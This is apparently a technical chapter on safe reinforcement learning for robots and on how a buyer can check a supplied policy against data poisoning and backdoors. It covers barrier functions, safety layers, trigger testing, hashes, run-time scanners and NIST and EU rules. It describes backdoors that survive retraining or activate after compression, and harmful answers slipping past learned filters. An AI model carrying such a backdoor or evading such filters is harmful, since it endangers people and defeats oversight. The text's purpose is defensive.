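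$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the policy proposes an input that breaks this inequality, a filter replaces it with the closest input that satisfies it.

Suppose that a robot drives towards a line it must not cross. Its distance from the line is d, its speed is v and its brakes can slow it by up to b = 4 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a natural choice is

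$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With acceleration a, this changes at the rate ḣ = −v − va/b. If α(h) = h (with time in seconds), the inequality becomes

$$a\;\le\;b\Big(\frac{h}{v}-1\Big).$$

The table shows what happens at 4 m/s if the policy always asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s².

| Distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Acceleration after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 4 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
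| 6 m | 4 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1 m | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

At 2 metres the robot has to brake fully, and it stops exactly at the line. Some older methods required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, a condition Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary. In this example, it would force the robot to brake fully whenever it moved towards the line, at any distance.

#### When the equations or sensors are wrong

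If a wet floor reduces braking to 3 m/s², a robot travelling at 4 m/s when it is 2 metres from the line will cross it at 2 m/s, even though the filter classifies its starting state as safe. The robot can also stop up to a metre past the line with working brakes if its distance sensor reads 1 metre too high.

Small errors need not be disastrous. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays inside a slightly enlarged safe set. Ames and colleagues add that if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, the inequality drives it back, because it requires h to rise whenever h is negative. But this works only if the system has control capacity to spare, and in the example, a negative h would require more than full braking. A designer should therefore calculate h assuming weaker braking than the robot is capable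 of, such as 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

Finding a suitable function h can be hard. The distance d alone would not work here, because its rate of change depends on the current speed and not directly on the acceleration. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) gives a way to handle such indirect control, but leaves open the case where the control also has limits. The robot avoids this difficulty because its stopping distance has a simple formula. *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes finding a valid function for general nonlinear systems as difficult.

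A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) shows that these filters can create unwanted resting points. For instance, if an obstacle lies directly between a robot and its goal, the smallest safe correction to "drive straight ahead" may be to stop, and the robot then stays there.

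### Learned safety layers

A learned safety layer also makes the smallest correction that meets a limit, but it learns from data how actions affect the cost. A simple version assumes that the next cost is approximately

$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)\,a,$$

where a is the size of the action and a network learns its effect g(s) from recorded transitions. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) used a safety layer to correct a simulated spaceship that had to avoid the walls of a corridor. The corrections became less frequent during training as the policy learned to avoid the walls itself.

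The layer's corrections can be no more accurate than the data it learns from. Suppose the current cost is 0.6, the limit is 1, and each unit of action adds 0.5 to the cost. If the policy proposes an action of 2, the next cost would be 1.6, so an accurate layer reduces the action to 0.8. If false records show only half the real effect, the layer predicts a cost of 1.1 and reduces the action only to 1.6. It then predicts a cost of exactly 1, but the true cost is 1.4.

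If the safety layer and the policy learn from the same log, they are likely to fail in the same places. In a camera's blind spot, for example, the layer would also learn that actions have no effect on cost. An engineer who sees few corrections might then conclude that the policy is safe.

### Exploring with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown quantity and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Safe exploration methods use these estimates to try only actions that would be safe even under a pessimistic prediction, then widen the set of allowed actions as data comes in.

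Suppose that a robot must learn how fast it can drive and still stop in time. At 1 m/s it stops with a metre to spare. Before any measurement, the model predicts a margin of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 metre at every speed. It also assumes that the margins at two speeds x apart have a correlation of

$$k=e^{-x^2/(2\ell^2)},$$

where ℓ sets how smoothly the margin changes with speed. If the measurement is exact, the model predicts a margin of k metres at a speed x away, with a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). If the robot may drive only at speeds where the prediction minus two standard deviations is at least zero, it can go up to 0.47ℓ faster. With ℓ = 1 m/s its next top speed is 1.47 m/s, and with ℓ = 2 m/s it is 1.94 m/s.

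Both cases use the same data, so the whole difference comes from the designer's assumption about smoothness. If the brakes fade suddenly at 1.6 m/s, the larger ℓ could lead the robot into danger. A false measurement would spread similarly, since it changes the predictions for all nearby speeds.

*ActSafe* (2024) applies this idea to a robot's dynamics. It makes a pessimistic estimate of which policies are safe, then chooses the one among them with the most uncertain outcomes, because it will provide the most information. Its guarantee assumes that the true dynamics belong to a particular class of smooth functions. In larger simulated tasks, including some with camera images, the paper reports significantly fewer violations than other methods, rather than none.

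### What each approach takes on trust

The table compares the approaches when an attacker or a fault has corrupted the records used to train the policy.

| Approach | What has to be right | Effect of false policy-training records |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with a verified model | Possible transitions, labels of unsafe states, live sensors | None |
| Shield with a sampled model | Samples, labels, live sensors | Can fail if it uses the same records |
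| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, control limits, definition of the safe set, live sensors | None, unless engineers fitted the equations to the same records |
| Learned safety layer | Recorded effects of actions on cost, live sensors | Tends to fail where the policy fails |
| Gaussian-process exploration | Smoothness assumption, measurements, live sensors | Can fail near false measurements it has used |

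A verified model is therefore worth the effort even if it is crude. For a robot near people, a model with only positions, speeds and a pessimistic braking distance may be enough, and engineers can check it against measurements not used in training. If a shield must learn from data, that data should come from different sensors than the policy's training data and, ideally, from different people.

### Harms that no state rule describes

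Shields and barrier functions need a precise definition of an unsafe state. The definition can cover more than position, since the water tank's rule covers valve timing and a shield can track earlier events. But somebody has to write the rule, and if it is incomplete, a correct shield will enforce it anyway, just as training enforces an incomplete cost function.

Nobody can write such a rule for a language model's answers. Developers can filter the model's output, but the filter is usually learned, and the safety-hacking experiments showed that harmful answers can get past it. Such a filter is therefore closer to a learned safety layer than to a shield with a verified model.

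Even robots with a shield can need a cost limit. A delivery robot's shield can keep it away from people, while a limit on average cost, enforced by a Lagrangian method or CPO, can restrict noise or wear that is acceptable in small amounts. If the cost records are false, the robot may be too noisy, but the shield will still keep it away from people.

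## Deciding whether to accept a trained policy

The buyer of a trained policy usually receives a finished network and a test report, but not the records behind them. The buyer can still check much of what the supplier claims. The six steps below come in this order because the earlier checks affect how far the buyer can rely on the later tests.

For example, a warehouse company plans to buy 40 robots that carry boxes along aisles where people also walk. Each robot would make 250 trips a day, so the fleet would make 10,000. A trip lasts up to 120 seconds, and each second that a robot moves faster than 0.5 m/s within a metre of a person has a cost of 1.

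The supplier trained the policy in another firm's simulator, using logs from earlier customers and a vision network from a public website. It claims an average cost of at most 0.05 per trip and reports a test of 1,000 trips with no recorded cost.

### 1. Write down the claim and the signals behind it

The buyer first states the claim precisely. An average cost of 0.05 per trip would let the fleet spend 500 seconds a day moving fast near people, and all of that time could fall on as few as five trips. If the buyer wants few bad trips rather than a low average, it needs a different claim.

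In its claim, the supplier should also state which version of the policy it tested, where it ran the test and any emergency brake that was active. A brake can hide the policy's unsafe commands, so a test with the brake enabled measures the robot and the brake together.

The buyer then lists every signal that the claim depends on:

| Signal | Source | Who could change it | Buyer's check |
|---|---|---|---|
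| Positions of people | Robot's sensors and the downloaded vision network | Network's publisher, supplier | Compare with separate cameras |
| Costs | Supplier's software | Supplier, anyone with access to its servers | Recompute from camera positions |
| Transitions | Simulator | Simulator's maker, supplier | Compare stopping distances on the warehouse floor |
| Actions carried out | Motor controller | Supplier | Compare commands with measured movement |
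| Old logs | Earlier customers' robots | Those customers, labelling contractors, supplier | Trace their origin and recompute a sample of costs |
| Final network | Supplier's server | Supplier, intruders, installers | Compare the installed file with the tested one |

This step identifies claims that nobody can check, but a full table does not show that any of its entries are true. If the supplier cannot explain how its software computed costs, that row stays blank and the 1,000-trip test is worth little.

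### 2. Check who could change each signal

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that an attacker may control part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the source code during training. They note that data poisoning applies to every kind of machine learning. Control of the source code matters when a supplier does the training. One attack in the taxonomy manipulates only the randomness in training to make the model less accurate on categories the attacker chooses.

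For each row of the table, the buyer therefore asks which people, including employees and contractors, had permission to change the signal. To use a backdoor, an attacker usually also needs some control over what the system observes later. In a warehouse, anyone who can leave a crate in an aisle has that control.

#### Hashes and records of origin

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a provider of web data can publish hashes for people who download the data to check. The supplier can do the same for its logs, simulator and networks. The buyer should get the hashes through a different channel from the files, since an intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it.

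A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but the data may already have been false by then, as with logs from a robot with a blind spot. To check for that, the buyer also needs a record of who collected the data, with which sensors, and who filtered or labelled it. A hash mismatch or a gap in that record is a reason not to accept the policy until the supplier explains it.

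The buyer should hash and test the exact file that runs on the robot. Small computers often run a compressed copy of a network, with its numbers stored less precisely. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after a widely used form of compression.

#### What inspection can miss

The supplier's own training is weak evidence that anything harmful in the downloaded vision network has been removed, because Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that survived further training.

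Scanning the network for backdoors is worth trying, but a clean result is only weak evidence that it has none. According to the taxonomy, most detection methods target image classifiers and assume a fixed trigger pattern. The taxonomy also cites two theoretical results. There is a way to plant provably undetectable backdoors, though it is unclear whether this is practical, and there is a proof that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

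If the origin of the vision network remains unknown, the company can ask the supplier to replace it and retrain the policy. If the supplier doesn't do this, the company should assume in the later steps that the network may be compromised.

### 3. Measure the cost again

The company next installs ceiling cameras and computes the cost from their recordings. The supplier should have no access to the cameras or the software.

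The cameras need a separate test. Staff could move a dummy into a robot's path 60 times, at speeds and distances that should count as violations. If the cameras detect all 60, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of such events. The dummy should also appear behind tall shelves and in dark corners, because the result applies only to the kinds of event the staff staged.

Suppose the robots' own monitor records violations on 8 of 1,000 trips, while the cameras record them on 20, including the same 8. Then the monitor missed at least 60% of the trips with violations. If it missed the same share of the cost during training, a policy with a recorded cost of 0.05 would have a true cost of at least 0.125.

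This step can therefore catch a false cost signal even if nobody knows how it became false. It can miss errors that both instruments share, for example if the cameras and the robots use the same software to detect people. It also misses harms outside the cost definition, such as a heavy box falling from a robot. If the two instruments disagree, the company should reject the supplier's cost figures even if the cameras show a cost within the limit, because training relied on the monitor.

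### 4. Test ordinary and unusual conditions

Suppose that a share p of trips contain a violation. If trips are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 clean trips, the upper bound on the rate of bad trips is about 0.3%. A policy with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

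| Clean trips | Upper bound on bad trips | Bad trips a day at that rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-10,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 95% |

The supplier's test does not establish the supplier's claim, even if every record is true. A bad trip can have a cost of up to 120, so if 0.3% of trips are bad, the average cost could be as high as 0.36, about seven times the limit of 0.05. Bringing this worst case down to the limit would take about 7,200 trips with no bad ones.

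These figures assume that test trips resemble later ones and do not influence each other. A thousand trips past the same two workers on a quiet afternoon provide less evidence than the formula implies. Because a robot that stands still commits no violations, the company should also require completed deliveries.

Repeated attempts weaken this test, as they do a Seldonian test. If the supplier submits ten versions that each have violations on 0.3% of trips, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The company should fix the number of trips in advance and keep a record of every failed attempt.

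#### Rare triggers

If a backdoor's trigger occurs on one trip in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 trips is

$$1-0.9999^{1{,}000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

A clean test therefore reduces suspicion only slightly. If the company thought there was a 10% chance of such a backdoor, 1,000 clean trips would lower that only to 9.1%, even if the trigger always caused a violation and the cameras always detected it. Once the whole fleet is running, the trigger would appear about once a day.

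With ten robots on loan, 30,000 trips would take 12 days and have a 95% chance of including the trigger. More ordinary trips would not help against a trigger that appears only when an attacker sets it up.

#### Choosing unusual conditions

The company can look for triggers by varying conditions such as lighting, floor markings, clothing, loads, crate positions and sensor readings, without showing the supplier the plan beforehand. In an area without people, it can also feed the robot readings that would not normally occur, like the accelerometer value that triggered one of the published backdoors.

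Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten factors with four settings each have more than a million combinations. But they have only 720 pairs of settings, and each trip covers 45 of those, so a few dozen well-chosen trips can cover every pair. These trips will catch a policy that fails when, say, a red crate appears under dim light. They can easily miss a trigger that requires three or more things at once, because any three factors have 64 combinations and 30 trips cover fewer than half of them. They would probably miss the published backdoor that responded to five vases in a cross.

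Failures are easiest to recognise when testers compare each unusual condition with an ordinary one. Suppose a robot has violations on 6 of 100 trips past a stack of blue crates, and on none of 100 similar trips without them. If the crates made no difference, all six violations would occur on the crate trips only 1.4% of the time. With 20 such comparisons, however, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 25% even if no condition mattered. The company should repeat the comparison on new trips before concluding that the crates cause the violations, and keep robots away from people in the meantime.

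### 5. Decide what to enforce at run time

The test results suggest that if the company could not accept a harm at the highest rate still consistent with its tests, something other than the policy should prevent it. After 1,000 clean trips, that rate is 30 bad trips a day. This might be tolerable for scuffed boxes, but not for robots moving fast near people.

Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from outputs that an attacker controls. Like a shield, a separate laser scanner in the warehouse could override the policy and slow or stop a robot near people.

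The company can test this protection without knowing what would trigger a backdoor. Engineers replace the policy with a program that always drives towards a dummy at full speed, and check whether the scanner stops the robot in time. A backdoor can harm people only through the commands it produces, and the program issues the worst of those commands directly.

If the scanner stops the robot in all of 300 varied attempts, the upper bound on the scanner's failure rate is about 1%. A trigger that appears on one trip in 10,000 would then cause a failure on at most one trip in a million, or once in 100 days for the fleet. An attacker who sets the trigger on every trip could still cause failures on 1% of them, so the company may need to test many more attempts. The calculation also assumes that the trigger does not appear mainly where the scanner works badly.

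A policy fails this test if the robot hits the dummy. It also fails if the robot stops late without hitting the dummy, because a late stop leaves no margin on a wetter floor. Passing rules out dangerous approaches only under the floors, loads and angles that the engineers tried. The test does not cover harms that the scanner does not detect, such as a robot blocking a fire exit.

### 6. Set the conditions for withdrawal

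The company should decide before deployment what would make it take the robots out of service. Otherwise, it has to make that decision after an incident, when stopping the fleet is expensive. Its conditions might include:

- any contact between a moving robot and a person
- a camera measurement that puts the average cost above the limit
- a hash that does not match the approved version
- news that someone tampered with a dataset, simulator or network the supplier used
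- a sharp rise in the number of times the scanner has to step in.

The last condition needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the scanner intervened on 2 of every 1,000 trips during testing, so the company expects 20 interventions a day. If interventions are independent, 36 or more would occur in a day by chance only about once in three and a half years, so 36 in a day is a reasonable threshold for stopping the fleet.

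This threshold would catch a fault that affects many robots, but not a trigger that adds one intervention a day. Someone should also review individual events in which the policy commanded high speed towards a person. If the same object or sensor reading keeps appearing in those events, it may be a trigger.

Withdrawing the policy also requires a fallback, such as an older policy or manual carts. The supplier should keep the training data so that, if someone detects a poisoning attack while the policy is in use, they can trace it to the responsible records with a method Vassilev and colleagues describe.

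An updated policy is a new policy and needs new checks. The NIST taxonomy lists three real incidents in which attackers poisoned systems that kept learning after release. One of those systems was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after less than 24 hours of contact with Twitter users. The warehouse company should therefore refuse automatic updates and turn off any learning that happens on the robots.

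### NIST guidance and EU law on poisoning

The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and sets no acceptable level of risk. It recommends protecting training data through access controls, validation, and records of its origin and integrity. It also advises organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing, because many defences have no proven guarantee.

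The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. A separate paragraph of the article covers errors and faults, and says that backup and fail-safe plans can provide robustness.

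Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no figure for how much poisoning a system must withstand. Its reference to unauthorised third parties fits an outside attacker better than a supplier that falsifies its own records. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to two dates:

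- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products listed in its Annex I, such as medical devices.

A maker can generally keep selling a model without meeting the new requirements if the first unit reached the EU market before the relevant date and the design has not changed significantly since. A recently bought system may therefore not meet Article 15.

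The warehouse robots fall under different rules because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and already addresses software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity.

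#### Technical standards in 2026

The most relevant standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is still a draft, numbered prEN 18282. It contains cybersecurity specifications intended to support Article 15, including separate clauses on preventing, detecting and responding to data poisoning and model poisoning, and on poisoning resistance tests and acceptance criteria. The public enquiry on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to the *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page of DIN, the German standards body.

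AI systems that follow a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has officially published, count as meeting the corresponding legal requirements. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the standards for high-risk AI was ready, and it covers quality management.

A broader European standard is already available. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, sets out 13 principles, including securing the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing, and monitoring behaviour. ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it.

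For now, the warehouse company's most direct way to get what it needs from the supplier is through their contract, which can require hashes, records of origin, notice of every update and permission to test the robots with the policy replaced.
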